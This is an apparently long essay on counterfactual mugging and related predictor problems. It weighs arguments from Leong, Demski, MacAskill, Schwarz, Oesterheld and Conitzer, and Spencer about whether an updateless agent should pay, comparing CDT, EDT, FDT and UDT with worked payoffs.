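Paying only on tails has the same payoffs as paying in the original mugging, and paying only on heads has those payoffs with heads and tails swapped. The new bet therefore combines two muggings on a single coin, each of which pays out on the side where the agent is asked for money in the other. An agent that pays in both gains money however the coin lands.

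The variant gets its name because it is a Prisoner's Dilemma between the agent on heads and the agent on tails, although only one of them ever exists. However the coin lands, refusing saves the agent $100, regardless of what it would have done had the coin landed the other way. But an agent that refuses in both cases for this reason gets nothing, while one that pays in both gets $9,900.

In this variant, an agent who would pay on both sides of the coin ends up $9,900 better off than one who would refuse on both, however the coin lands. The argument for paying therefore doesn't need to average over the two outcomes, which Leong objected to in the original mugging.

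### Counting only live possibilities

Leong argued against the principle that an agent should consider only possibilities consistent with what it knows. Under this principle, an agent that knows the coin landed tails compares only possibilities in which it landed tails. The principle is close to the Decision-Tree Separability that Gustafsson relies on, and it gives an agent its best reason to keep the $100 in the mugging, since the $10,000 appears only in possibilities where the coin landed heads.

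The principle seems to do badly in the new bet. On tails, the agent ignores heads, sees a demand for $100 and a prediction it can no longer change, and refuses. It would also refuse on heads, so it gets $0 however the coin lands. Leong argued to Demski that this was a mathematical result needing few assumptions, and that it was hard to avoid concluding that updateful reasoning doesn't quite succeed by its own standards.

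The table shows that an agent who refuses on both sides ends up with less real money in each branch than one who pays on both, but not that the principle leads an agent to refuse on both sides. The principle requires the agent to hold the coin result fixed, but doesn't specify what the agent should assume about how it would have acted on heads.

Suppose the coin has landed tails. Let r be the probability that the agent would have paid on heads, given that it pays now, and let s be the probability that it would have paid on heads, given that it refuses now. Then paying is worth 10,000r − 100 and refusing is worth 10,000s, so paying is better if

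r − s > 1%.

If the agent treats its choice on heads as independent of its choice on tails, r equals s and it refuses. If it thinks the two choices are even slightly linked, it pays. Both calculations obey the principle, because in each the agent considers only possibilities in which the coin landed tails.

CDT refuses because paying on tails has no effect on a prediction about heads. EDT pays if the agent sees its choices on heads and tails as sufficiently correlated, and it gets $9,900 however the coin lands. But EDT refuses in the original mugging, so Leong's argument needs a second assumption, that the agent should treat the two choices as independent. He later acknowledged this.

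Another commenter wondered why an agent that sees tails can't refuse while remaining disposed to pay on heads, which would bring it $10,000. Leong answered that an agent that adopts this policy before the toss gets the $10,000 only half the time. An agent that waits until it has seen the coin would have adopted the opposite policy on heads by the same reasoning, so it refuses on both sides and gets nothing.

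This exchange also complicates the lesson Leong drew from the bet, that we should evaluate policies rather than individual acts. The agent in the commenter's question evaluates whole policies but still goes wrong, because it ranks them by what they earn in the branch it has observed and doesn't notice that its choices are linked. To get the $9,900, an agent has to either recognize the link or rank policies by their expected earnings under the prior.

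### Whether the two choices are linked

The main objection to Leong's argument came from a commenter who accepted that an agent should pay in the new bet but denied that this has any bearing on the mugging. He argued that the new bet is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which paying "logically causes" the predictor to hand over $10,000 in the real world, because the agent's choices on the two sides of the coin are linked. The agent pays to benefit itself and doesn't need to care about a counterpart in an unreal branch. In the mugging, only that counterpart could benefit, so he concluded that an agent can consistently pay in the new bet and refuse in the mugging.

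Leong agreed that paying in the new bet doesn't commit an agent to paying in the mugging, but he defended treating the agent's choices on heads and on tails as independent. The agent observes different things in the two cases, so it could pay in one and refuse in the other, whereas two exact copies in the same situation would have to choose alike. He also preferred to set aside what an agent knows about how it decides. An agent that knew it always maximized utility could rule out every act except the one it was going to choose, leaving it nothing to compare.

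The commenter responded with a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, one in a room with green walls and the other in one with blue walls. The twins observe different things too, but we should still expect them both to cooperate or both to defect. He thought the coin result was like the color of the walls, a detail that distinguishes the agent from its counterpart without affecting what either decides.

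Leong later agreed with the commenter. An agent can know that it would do the same thing on heads and tails without yet knowing what it will do. That answers the worry about self-knowledge, because the agent can still compare paying on both sides with refusing on both.

*Counterfactual Mugging* stipulates that nothing else in reality will change whatever the agent does, so on tails the agent gets no money however closely its choices are linked. The new bet drops that condition.

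Leong still thought that the new bet greatly strengthened the case for paying in the mugging by removing the strongest objection, the principle of counting only live possibilities. But the bet doesn't refute that principle, because an agent that follows EDT can keep it and collect the $9,900. Leong had also dismissed intermediate positions, such as caring about unreal branches only in cases like the Prisoner's Dilemma, as "an unprincipled fudge". EDT isn't open to that charge, because it applies the same rule in both bets, choosing the act that is the best news about the real branch.

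The argument does apply to agents that follow CDT, but these agents already take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and leave with less than agents that take one. They can defend refusing in the same way, because given the prediction already made, refusing leaves them $100 better off. Anyone who finds this defence convincing in Newcomb's problem has no new reason to reject it here.

### A different price on each side

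Leong tried to repair the argument by making the two sides less alike. In his revised bet, the predictor asks for $200 on tails and still asks for $100 on heads. A consistent agent that would pay on heads might now refuse on tails, for example because its rule is to pay up to $150. Leong suspected that the agent would then have to choose by considering whole strategies rather than only its own branch.

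The repair doesn't seem to work, because the objection doesn't depend on an automatic implication. If the price on tails is c dollars, an agent that counts only live possibilities should pay whenever r − s is above c/10,000. Raising the price from $100 to $200 raises the threshold from 1% to 2%. An agent that would pay $200 for a good chance of $10,000 would almost certainly pay $100 for it. The same reasoning leads to paying on both sides, so the difference in price is as irrelevant as a difference in the color of the walls.

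A much higher price could weaken the link. If the predictor asks for $9,000 on tails, paying on both sides still beats refusing on both, by $1,000 on tails and $9,900 on heads. But an agent might think that refusing to give up $9,000 is poor evidence about whether it would give up $100 on heads. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that it would have paid on heads despite refusing on tails, refusing has an expected value of $2,000 and paying is worth at most $1,000, so it refuses. If it would have refused on heads as well, it gets nothing on either side.

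Here, though, the agent misses out because it doesn't know enough about how its own choices are related. If it were certain that refusing on tails meant it would also refuse on heads, it would pay, assuming it also knew that an agent willing to pay $9,000 would pay $100. If it were certain that it would have paid on heads anyway, it would refuse and collect $10,000. So even in this version, an agent that knows how its choices are related has no reason to count branches that aren't real.

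### One dollar against a million dollars of damage

Leong returned to the bet in 2026, after reading Kendiukhov's essay on the independence axiom and Garrabrant's complaint about utility theory, which the essay quotes. In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, he replaces the reward with a threat and spells out the order of events:

1. The predictor tosses a coin.
2. It predicts what the agent would have done had the coin landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope.
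3. It explains the whole arrangement to the agent, including how the coin landed, and asks for $1.
4. The agent pays or refuses.
5. The predictor opens the envelope. If the prediction is that the agent would have refused, it inflicts $1 million of damage on the agent.

| Policy | Coin lands tails | Coin lands heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | −$1 | −$1 |
| Pay on tails only | −$1,000,001 | $0 |
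| Pay on heads only | $0 | −$1,000,001 |
| Refuse on both | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

In the 2019 bet, an agent that refused on both sides only missed out on money. Here it loses money in every branch. This still isn't a Dutch book, because the agent hasn't accepted any bets that it thought were fair. Leong wanted to "explode" what Hammond called consequentialism, the rule that an agent should consider only what is still possible. He thinks the bet shows how much an agent can lose by treating the other branch as worthless, since giving up $1 in either branch prevents a $1 million loss in the other.

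The higher stakes make refusal look more foolish, but they also strengthen the objection from linked choices. An agent that counts only live possibilities should now pay if r − s is above one in a million. Almost any suspicion that its choices are linked is therefore enough to justify paying, even if the agent doesn't care at all about the branch that didn't happen.

Leong argues that even if perfect predictors can't exist, a decision theory that fails with them probably has a deeper problem. The bet doesn't need a perfect predictor, although without one the advantage of paying is no longer certain. If the predictor is equally accurate about agents that would pay and agents that would refuse, paying on both sides does better on average within each branch as long as its accuracy is above 50.00005% (50.5% for the 2019 bet).

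One reader pointed out that the new version is extortion, whereas the old one was closer to a bribe. He attributed to Yudkowsky the view that agents should give in to bribes but not to extortion, because giving in to extortion makes people more likely to try it again. Leong told him to assume that nobody will find out, that the agent can't deter the predictor, and that the predictor will never do anything like this again. Those assumptions answer the objection, but the 2019 bet didn't need them.

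Another reader asked whether the predictor could always finish its calculation, since an agent might base its choice on a prediction of what the predictor will do. Leong suggested a time limit, after which the predictor would treat no answer as a refusal. The reader thought this changed the subject to how an imperfect reasoner should behave, which depends on how the reasoner is imperfect.

The longest exchange began with a reader who said he didn't care about the other branch because it didn't exist. Leong replied that, from the other branch, this one doesn't exist. The reader still disagreed, saying "Every route to me getting punished goes through my non-existent alter." Someone else then explained that the prediction is a fact about the real world. The way the reader decides causes both the prediction and his choice, and he had just said he would refuse, so he should expect the envelope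 to contain a prediction of refusal and $1 million of damage to follow.

That explanation is correct, but it helps the objector more than it helps Leong. It tells the reader to pay because of what his choice reveals about an envelope in front of him. He can accept every word of it and go on ignoring branches that don't exist. (By the end, the reader was no longer sure who knew what and when. Leong admitted that his edits to the wording had probably added to the confusion.)

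Another commenter questioned what the bet proves, since a scenario designed to exploit CDT doesn't show that UDT always does at least as well. The commenter suspected that CDT was vulnerable but not dominated. Someone replied that dominance means little until somebody specifies which problems count.

If the payoff in each branch depends only on the agent's policy, no refuser can do better in every branch than an updateless agent that maximizes expected money. A policy that did better in every branch would have a higher average under any prior, so the updateless agent would have chosen it. When cousin_it first proposed the bet, he said he couldn't think of a case where an agent that ignores unreal branches is certain to get more, and there is none within this class of problems. But a refuser can still do better in a particular branch, as it does by $100 on tails in the mugging.

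### Gains in every branch and gains in some

Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* had already drawn a distinction that explains why Leong's bet and the mugging differ. It separates all-upside cases, where updateless reasoning is better for the agent in the situation it is in, from mixed-upside cases, where the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in.

His example of an all-upside case is Agent Simulates Predictor, a form of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction before it chooses. If it does this and takes both boxes because the prediction is already settled, a predictor that foresees this will leave the opaque box empty. An agent that ignores what it could work out and takes only the opaque box finds the million in it, so the agent making the choice gets the gain. The mugging is mixed-upside, because paying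 helps on heads and hurts on tails.

Demski says that the advantage of paying in a mixed-upside case is "quite subjective" because it depends on the prior. In the mugging, a prior that made tails nearly certain would favour refusing. In Leong's 2019 bet, if q is the prior probability of tails, the advantage of paying on both sides over refusing on both is

9,900q + 9,900(1 − q) = 9,900,

whatever q is. Two agents with completely different priors would agree on it, and so would an agent that had already seen the coin. That makes Leong's bet all-upside, and it is why the bet can't settle the dispute about the mugging, which concerns whether to keep using the prior after the coin has landed.

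Demski says a decision theory can handle all-upside cases updatelessly without doing the same in mixed-upside cases. Asymptotic decision theory, an earlier proposal, did this. Demski thinks a natural theory is unlikely to do the reverse. If he is right, an agent that pays in the mugging will probably pay in Leong's bet too, but Leong needs the converse inference, from paying in the bet to paying in the mugging.

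A commenter objected that the gains go to different possible selves in both kinds of case. He argued that the cases differ because the agent in the mugging exists whatever it does, while in Agent Simulates Predictor a different choice can make the agent's present situation impossible. Demski agreed and restated his distinction in terms of commitments. Committing in an all-upside case rules out some possible worlds in a way that is definitely an improvement, while committing in a mixed-upside case is a gamble.

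Another commenter saw little use in the distinction, because the argument from self-modification supports updateless choice in both kinds of case. Demski was less sure that updateless choice could work in both. It seemed to him that all-upside cases allow good general guarantees, while mixed-upside cases require compromise, particularly when the uncertainty is about a mathematical fact such as a digit of pi. He found it plausible that an agent needs a different mechanism for each.

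Cousin_it also tried to turn the original mugging into a case where paying leaves the agent better off however the coin lands. Suppose an agent can bet on the coin at even odds before the toss. A refuser that doesn't bet gets $0 either way. A payer can bet $5,050 on tails. If the coin lands heads, it gets $10,000 from the predictor and loses the bet, leaving it with $4,950. If the coin lands tails, it wins the bet and pays the predictor $100, again leaving it with $4,950. Whatever the refuser bets, the payer can choose a bet that leaves it $4,950 ahead of the refuser in both cases, and the refuser can never be ahead of the payer in both.

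With the side bet, a payer can turn its average advantage into a certain one, whether or not choices on different sides of the coin are linked. Leong replied that the agent in the mugging doesn't hear about the bet in advance, and that if it did, it could commit itself to paying. The side bet also doesn't change the decision after tails, because by then the agent has won its $5,050 and can still keep another $100 by refusing.

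## How to judge an agent when a prediction of it sets the payoff

The agent in Nesov's problem hears of the bet too late to place side bets on the coin, so people who favor paying often appeal to a more general standard, that rational agents should win. Yudkowsky used this standard against CDT in his post on Newcomb's problem. He thought there was little point in calling people who take one box irrational if they keep leaving with a million dollars. Nesov ended his post by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as winning.

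Refusers can also claim to win. Suppose 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers each face the mugging once, and half of each group's coins land tails. The payers make $4.95 million in total and the refusers make nothing. But among the people the predictor asks for money, the 500 payers lose $50,000 in total and the 500 refusers lose nothing. Who wins depends on whether we count everyone who faced the coin toss or only those whose coin landed tails.

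### Whose results count

One of the main arguments for FDT in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) is that its followers do better than followers of CDT in Newcomb's problem, and better than followers of either CDT or EDT in Parfit's hitchhiker. In that problem, a driver finds a man stranded in the desert and rescues him only if she predicts that he will pay her once they reach town, so a man who would refuse once safe stays in the desert. Levinstein and Soares defend the same theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020).

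The hitchhiker case is easier for FDT than the mugging. The man who pays in town is alive because he was going to pay, so he has already benefited from the policy, whereas the agent that pays on tails in the mugging has received nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange to want to hide the correct theory of rationality from her. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, replies that this depends on what the parent knows. A parent who knew what was in the opaque boxes when the daughter didn't would hope that she followed CDT. In the mugging, too, a parent who doesn't know how the coin landed should hope that the daughter is disposed to pay, but one who has seen tails should hope that she refuses.

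In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post based on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz grants that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. But he would rather compare theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. If we apply this measure to the mugging and take the request for $100 as given, an agent who refuses always ends up $100 better off than one who pays. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his measure is the right one.

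Two principles from the debate over CDT also conflict here. The first, which Schwarz discusses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, is that you shouldn't choose an act if you know it would leave you worse off than some identifiable alternative. Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a matching one for sequences of choices. Paying on tails violates the principle for single acts, because the agent knows that refusing would leave it $100 better off. A refuser that buys the $1,000 contract violates the principle for sequences, because declining the contract and then paying would leave it $1,000 better off however the coin landed.

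### Fair problems

A refuser can also attribute the payer's higher average to the predictor rewarding irrationality. Decision theorists have long accepted that being irrational is sometimes an advantage. Schwarz gives the example of a man whom nobody blackmails because he is known to expose blackmailers even when it ruins him. If someone blackmailed him anyway and he could escape ruin by paying $1, Schwarz thinks he obviously should, because he could no longer avoid being blackmailed.

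Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this excuse works only in unfair problems. If a being gives money to everyone who follows CDT and tortures everyone who follows FDT, we learn nothing about either theory from the results, because a being could punish the followers of any theory in the same way. According to MacAskill's critique, they call a problem fair if the agent has no false beliefs and its payoff "depends only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand". They claim that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT in all fair problems.

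On a strict reading of this definition, the mugging isn't fair. If the coin lands heads, the agent does nothing, and its payoff depends on what it would have done on tails. The version of the paper that Schwarz refereed refers instead to the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior". By that definition the mugging is fair, because the payoff doesn't depend on which theory the agent follows or why it would pay.

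The reversed bet from the 2009 thread, in which No-mega rewards agents that would have refused the predictor, makes it harder to say what "the dilemma at hand" includes. The agent makes no choice in No-mega's bet, so a defender of FDT might call it unfair to reward the agent for how it would behave in some other dilemma. But the agent also makes no choice in the mugging when the coin lands heads. The only difference is that we count heads and tails as parts of one problem and No-mega as a separate one.

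The 2009 thread also includes a problem in which either No-mega or the predictor may appear. Committing to pay is better only if No-mega's chance of appearing is below about a third. If the two are equally likely, payers average $2,475 and refusers $5,000. This problem is as fair as the mugging, because the payoff depends only on chance and on whether the agent would pay. So fairness alone doesn't favour payers, who do better on average only if predictors that reward paying are common enough relative to those that reward refusing.

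Schwarz objects that "depends" is ambiguous too. Defenders of EDT will say we should look at what the agent's behaviour is evidence for, and by that measure EDT often does better than FDT. Defenders of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can find a reading of "depends" on which FDT does better in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

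Commenting on MacAskill's critique, Demski suggested a more exact standard, which represents a decision problem as a one-player game, drawn as a tree of chance events and choices. Each policy is scored by its expected value under the probabilities in the tree. Such a tree can't include a being that punishes followers of a particular theory, so the standard doesn't need a separate definition of fairness. UDT picks the best policy for the whole tree, while CDT also requires each choice to be best from the point where the agent makes it.

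This defines winning precisely, but it uses the prior average, which the refuser objects to. Demski defended the choice by saying that every decision problem should come with a definite procedure for putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do under that procedure. In the mugging, the procedure includes the coin toss. The refuser can accept this as a way to rate agent designs and still ask why an agent that knows where it is in the decision tree should choose by the value of the whole tree.

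MacAskill didn't find the prior average a compelling standard either. Suppose he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and likes hummus better. Choosing by the prior seems to mean ordering avocado. Demski replied that the best policy by the prior is to order whichever one you turn out to like, so UDT orders hummus. This reply works for the example only because what he would order if he liked hummus better doesn't affect what he would get if he liked avocado better.

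### Choosing a certain loss

MacAskill's main objection to FDT is that it violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent should choose the option with the highest utility when it is certain what situation it is in and what each option will bring. With no uncertainty left, the agent doesn't need a theory of expected utility to decide.

He illustrates this with a case called Bomb, in which an agent has to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in the left box if she expected the agent to take the right one, and otherwise put nothing in it. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, she wrote that she had predicted the agent would take the right box. The agent is the last person in the universe,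 so nobody will learn from its choice. According to MacAskill, FDT implies that the agent should take the left box and burn, because agents that would do so almost always find the left box empty and save $100.

Paying in the mugging violates Guaranteed Payoffs just as clearly, since the agent knows it will lose $100 by paying and nothing by refusing. If the principle is correct, it settles the question in favor of refusing.

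Demski compared the complaint about Bomb to a gambler taking a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, losing, and saying the bet now looks foolish. Judged by the prior probabilities, taking the left box is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion. He added that FDT gives almost no weight to the situation MacAskill describes, because the problem makes it almost impossible for an agent that would take the left box.

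The second part of this answer doesn't apply to the mugging, because half of all payers see tails. The first part does, but the gambler has already placed his bet and can't get his money back, while the agents in Bomb and in the mugging are still deciding whether to take the loss. Demski's comparison explains why a losing policy can have been a good one, but not whether an agent that can still avoid the loss should accept it.

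Another commenter on Schwarz's post defended FDT by arguing that some of the cases against it are impossible. A blackmailer who always predicts correctly doesn't blackmail people who would refuse to pay, so a follower of FDT never faces ruin. Schwarz replied that he had meant the predictors to be fallible. The defence wouldn't help payers in the mugging anyway, because even a perfect predictor asks them for $100 whenever the coin lands tails.

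MacAskill would judge the agent and the act separately. On his "global" version of CDT, we can assess acts, people and rules by their effects, so the right act may come from the wrong sort of person to be. In the mugging, this implies that an agent should become a payer if it gets the chance before the prediction, but that refusing is still the right act once the coin lands tails. Demski objected that agents following CDT or EDT would choose to switch to FDT for many later problems, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. This is the argument from reflective consistency again, and a global causalist can accept the switch and still hold that refusing is the right act.

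### What counts as the same decision

FDT pays in the mugging because the agent's decision procedure also determines the prediction. MacAskill objects that a predictor needn't run or represent that procedure. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might do better than chance just by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT would then seem to treat the link between the agent's choice and the prediction as merely statistical, and take both boxes.

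Suppose the predictor in the mugging also based her predictions on nationality. She would pay Scots on heads and give the English nothing, whatever the individual agent would do. Being willing to pay would earn an agent nothing, so FDT would presumably refuse. Demski accepted that FDT might sensibly treat such predictors differently. He also suggested a case with a partial link between Scots' decisions, where some decide alike because they read the same fairy tale as children. If the agent had decided differently, those Scots might have too, though perhaps not enough of them to change the prediction.

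MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical systems run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the foreigners use the sign to mark negative numbers, as we do, their calculator computes something different from ours. If they use it to mark positive numbers, the two calculators compute the same thing in different notation. Demski replied that anyone who thinks minds are computations needs such facts anyway, but he agreed that FDT has no finished account of what would be different if a decision procedure gave another output.

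Schwarz makes a related point with a case called Procreation. A man wonders whether to have a child, knowing it would make his life miserable. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man might well not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Under FDT he should therefore have the child, and followers of CDT lead better lives.

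These problems are serious for FDT as a general theory, but less serious for the case for paying. Nesov stipulates that the predictor can tell what the agent would do, and an agent can choose the policy that is best under the prior without a theory of when two machines compute the same thing. Refuting FDT would remove one reason to pay, but it would not show that the payer is mistaken.

### Losing money when walking away is free

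Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, looked for a stricter test than who ends up richer. They point out that any theory does worse than some rival in a problem that rewards the rival's followers. But nobody can use such rewards to make an agent lose money it could have kept by walking away, so an agent that loses money this way can't blame unfair rewards. Other people also have a reason to seek out such an agent, because they can profit from it, whereas nobody profits from offering Newcomb's problem.

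In the Adversarial Offer, a seller sells two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer can take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer takes therefore has a 25% chance of containing $3. Buying it has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so EDT recommends buying nothing.

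CDT recommends buying a box. At least one of the two boxes must contain $3, so the buyer's probabilities for each box being full add up to at least 100%, and at least one box must have a probability of 50% or more. Under CDT, the buyer doesn't lower that probability to reflect their own choice, so the expected gain from buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this average loss into a certain one by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A buyer who follows CDT foresees that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

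Demski reaches a similar result in *Dutch-Booking CDT*. He uses Death in Damascus, a problem in which a man can stay where he is or run, and Death waits wherever it predicts he will be. While he is deciding, CDT gives him an even chance of escaping. A bookmaker offers him a bet that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if he survives, which CDT values at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. Once he has acted, he expects to die whatever he did. The bookmaker then offers him 0.5 for a promise to pay back 3 if he survives. He accepts, the two promises cancel out, and he has lost 0.5 whether he lives or dies.

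A commenter objected that adding bets can change which act is best, and Demski responded by using smaller bets. He later replaced the argument with a more general one, in which an agent buys a bet shortly before it acts and sells it back at a loss while deciding. He concludes that CDT and EDT should agree about the value of any act the agent has some chance of taking.

In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer relies on his Guaranteed Principle rather than on exploitation. The principle says that a rational agent prefers a decision in which some option is known to yield $n to one in which every option yields less than $n. The reason is that a rational agent doesn't mind having more options, since it can choose well among them.

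Spencer applies the principle to a case in which an agent chooses between two rooms. The first room gives the agent $35. The second contains an envelope with $40 and two boxes that hold $100 between them. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to take one of the boxes, all the money is in the other. If she expected it to take the envelope, each box holds $50. CDT never recommends the envelope, because the values it gives to the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more. A follower of CDT knows that it would pick a box and probably find it empty, so it takes the $35 in the first room.

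| Case | What a follower of CDT does | What it could have had | What EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Offer | Buys a box and loses $0.25 on average | $0 | Buy nothing |
| The offer to cancel | Pays $0.20 | $0 | Refuse both offers |
| Death in Damascus with bets | Loses 0.5 units for certain | No loss | Decline the first bet |
| Two rooms | Takes $35 | $40 | Enter the second room and take the envelope |

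Defenders of CDT have several replies. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that CDT recommends the risky option in cases like Spencer's only if the agent is risk-neutral. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a buyer could judge each box by the worst of several probability distributions, in which case he would buy neither. Schwarz holds that you should remain in a stable state of indecision when, for every act, supposing that you will choose it makes some other act look better.

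Another repair is to have a CDT agent follow the policy it would have committed to earlier. The agent then avoids paying on Monday, but Oesterheld and Conitzer show that its later choices can depend on something trivial. Suppose "earlier" means just before the agent's first choice. If the agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, and the predictor studies it on Friday, the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem on Saturday. Without the peppermint decision, its first choice comes after the prediction, so it takes both boxes. In the mugging, whether such an agent pays would likewise depend on whether it had been offered a peppermint before the prediction.

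### Why refusing passes these tests

None of these arguments counts against refusing to pay in the mugging. An agent that follows EDT avoids every loss in the table and still keeps its $100 on tails. CDT incurs those losses because it ignores what the agent's choice reveals about a prediction that still affects the payoff, whereas in the mugging the prediction no longer affects the payoff once the coin has landed tails.

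The refuser passes Oesterheld and Conitzer's test because it walks away and loses nothing. The result for the payer depends on when we apply the test, and the test includes no rule for that. If we apply it after the coin lands, it counts against the payer, who hands over $100 when it could have walked away for free. If we apply it before the toss, the payer has accepted a gamble with an expected value of $4,950, which is hardly a voluntary loss.

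Demski's Dutch book doesn't apply either, because it requires an act that CDT and EDT value differently. After the coin lands tails, the two theories agree on the value of paying and on the value of refusing.

One might compare the refuser, who wants to bind itself before the toss and resists afterwards, to the buyer who pays on Monday to escape his own choice on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer explain why some changes of mind are easier to excuse than others. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT changes its mind once the prediction is complete, and a follower of EDT does so when it sees into transparent boxes. Nothing like this happens to the buyer between Monday and Tuesday. In the mugging, the coin lands and the agent learns the result, so the refuser has the same excuse as the follower of EDT.

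Spencer's principle comes closest to being a problem for the refuser, at least when the refuser buys the $1,000 contract. The refuser then pays to have fewer options, and Spencer thinks a rational agent never needs protection from its own way of choosing. But he compares decisions that differ only in the extra options. In his case, the predictor has already filled the boxes, so avoiding the second room doesn't change what is in them. The contract also changes the prediction, and therefore what the agent gets on heads.

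Spencer also denies that an agent must be irrational if others can exploit it over time. In a case he adapts from Ahmed, an agent makes two choices that together cost it $15 for certain, though another pair would have gained it $25. He treats the agent at the two times as two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of whom chooses sensibly given what it knows. We can describe the refuser before the toss and the refuser after tails in much the same way.

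### Might the agent be the prediction?

Even a selfish agent that would otherwise refuse might have a reason to pay if it may exist only inside the predictor's model. A commenter on LessWrong made a similar suggestion about Schwarz's blackmail case, arguing that the story doesn't say whether the person being blackmailed is real or hypothetical, and that by refusing to pay he makes it likely that he is hypothetical. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real version of himself and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

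A better version of the suggestion is that the predictor runs a simulation that has experiences. A commenter on MacAskill's critique pointed out that the right choice in Bomb then depends on what the simulation sees. If the simulation sees an empty left box, an agent that sees a bomb knows that it is real and that the predictor made a mistake, so even UDT takes the right box. If the simulation sees a bomb too, the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. But a thoroughly selfish agent would still take the right box, because if it is the simulation, it will stop existing whatever it chooses, and if it is real, the left box will kill it. To have a reason to take the left box, an agent that might be the simulation has to care about its original.

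Suppose the agent in the mugging does care about its original's money. What it should do can then depend on the number of simulations, even though that number seems irrelevant to the bet. Say the predictor runs n simulations on heads, tells each one that the coin landed tails, and uses the answer of one picked at random. On tails, it speaks only to the real agent.

An agent that follows CDT first has to estimate how likely it is to be a simulation. It might give equal weight to each simulation and to the real agent on tails, in which case it is a simulation with probability n/(n + 1). Its own answer then has a 1/n chance of being the one that counts. Paying is worth

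n/(n + 1) × 10,000/n − 1/(n + 1) × 100 = 9,900/(n + 1),

which is positive for any number of simulations. But the agent might instead keep heads and tails at one half each and divide the half for heads among the simulations. Paying is then worth

½ × 10,000/n − ½ × 100 = 5,000/n − 50,

so it should pay if there are fewer than 100 simulations and refuse if there are more.

An EDT agent can avoid this result by treating its own answer as evidence about what all the simulations answer. If heads and tails each have probability one half, paying then has an expected value of $4,950, however many simulations there are. But if the predictor works without running simulations, the agent knows that it is real and refuses again. An updateless agent pays in all these cases.

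There is always at least one simulation if any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent must itself be conscious. But the decision to pay would then depend on a strong assumption about minds, and a predictor that is right 60% of the time presumably doesn't need such a model. The simulation argument gives a good reason to pay when the agent can't trust what it has heard about the coin, but that is a different problem from Nesov's.

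### Whether a predictable agent has a choice

Someone might object that an agent has no real choice if a predictor can foresee what it will do. Its answer would already be settled, so it would make no sense to call that answer rational or irrational.

A predictor that is right slightly more than half the time is enough to make paying the better policy by the prior, so the bet doesn't require the agent's answer to be settled in any deep sense. People are at least that predictable, and we still regard them as making choices. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people online. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

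An agent can still make a choice that is perfectly predicted. We can predict that a strong chess player will take an undefended queen because taking it is a good move, and the player takes it for the same reason. If the predictor in the mugging works out what the agent will conclude about paying, the agent's reasoning explains both its answer and the prediction. The agent can't skip the reasoning on the ground that the result is fixed, because that reasoning helps fix the result.

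Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a deterministic computer program whose code the seller knows. If being predictable meant that an agent couldn't follow CDT, no such program could follow it, which they find unsatisfactory. The objection would also prevent anyone from defending either paying or refusing as rational, because if predictable agents can't choose irrationally, they can't choose rationally either.

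An agent could try to escape prediction by tossing its own coin, but tossing a coin is itself an option that the predictor can respond to, even if it can't foresee how the coin will land. In a variant of Adversarial Offer, the seller leaves both boxes empty if she expects the buyer to randomize.

### A card game with an ordinary opponent

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* describes a game that has the same structure as counterfactual mugging but only ordinary players. This helps because a being that reads minds and hands out $10,000 may seem too strange to teach us much about rational choice. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars, so she wants Bob to think the card is low. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high, so he does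 best on average by stating what he believes.

They play only once. Bob is in another room and can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks. Alice looks at her card and sees that it is low. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best possible result for her. If she hides it, the best she can hope for is that Bob stays undecided.

The trouble is that if Alice always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high.

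| What Alice does with a low card | Card is low | Card is high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows it | $0 | −$1.00 | −$0.50 |
| Hides it | −$0.25 | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |

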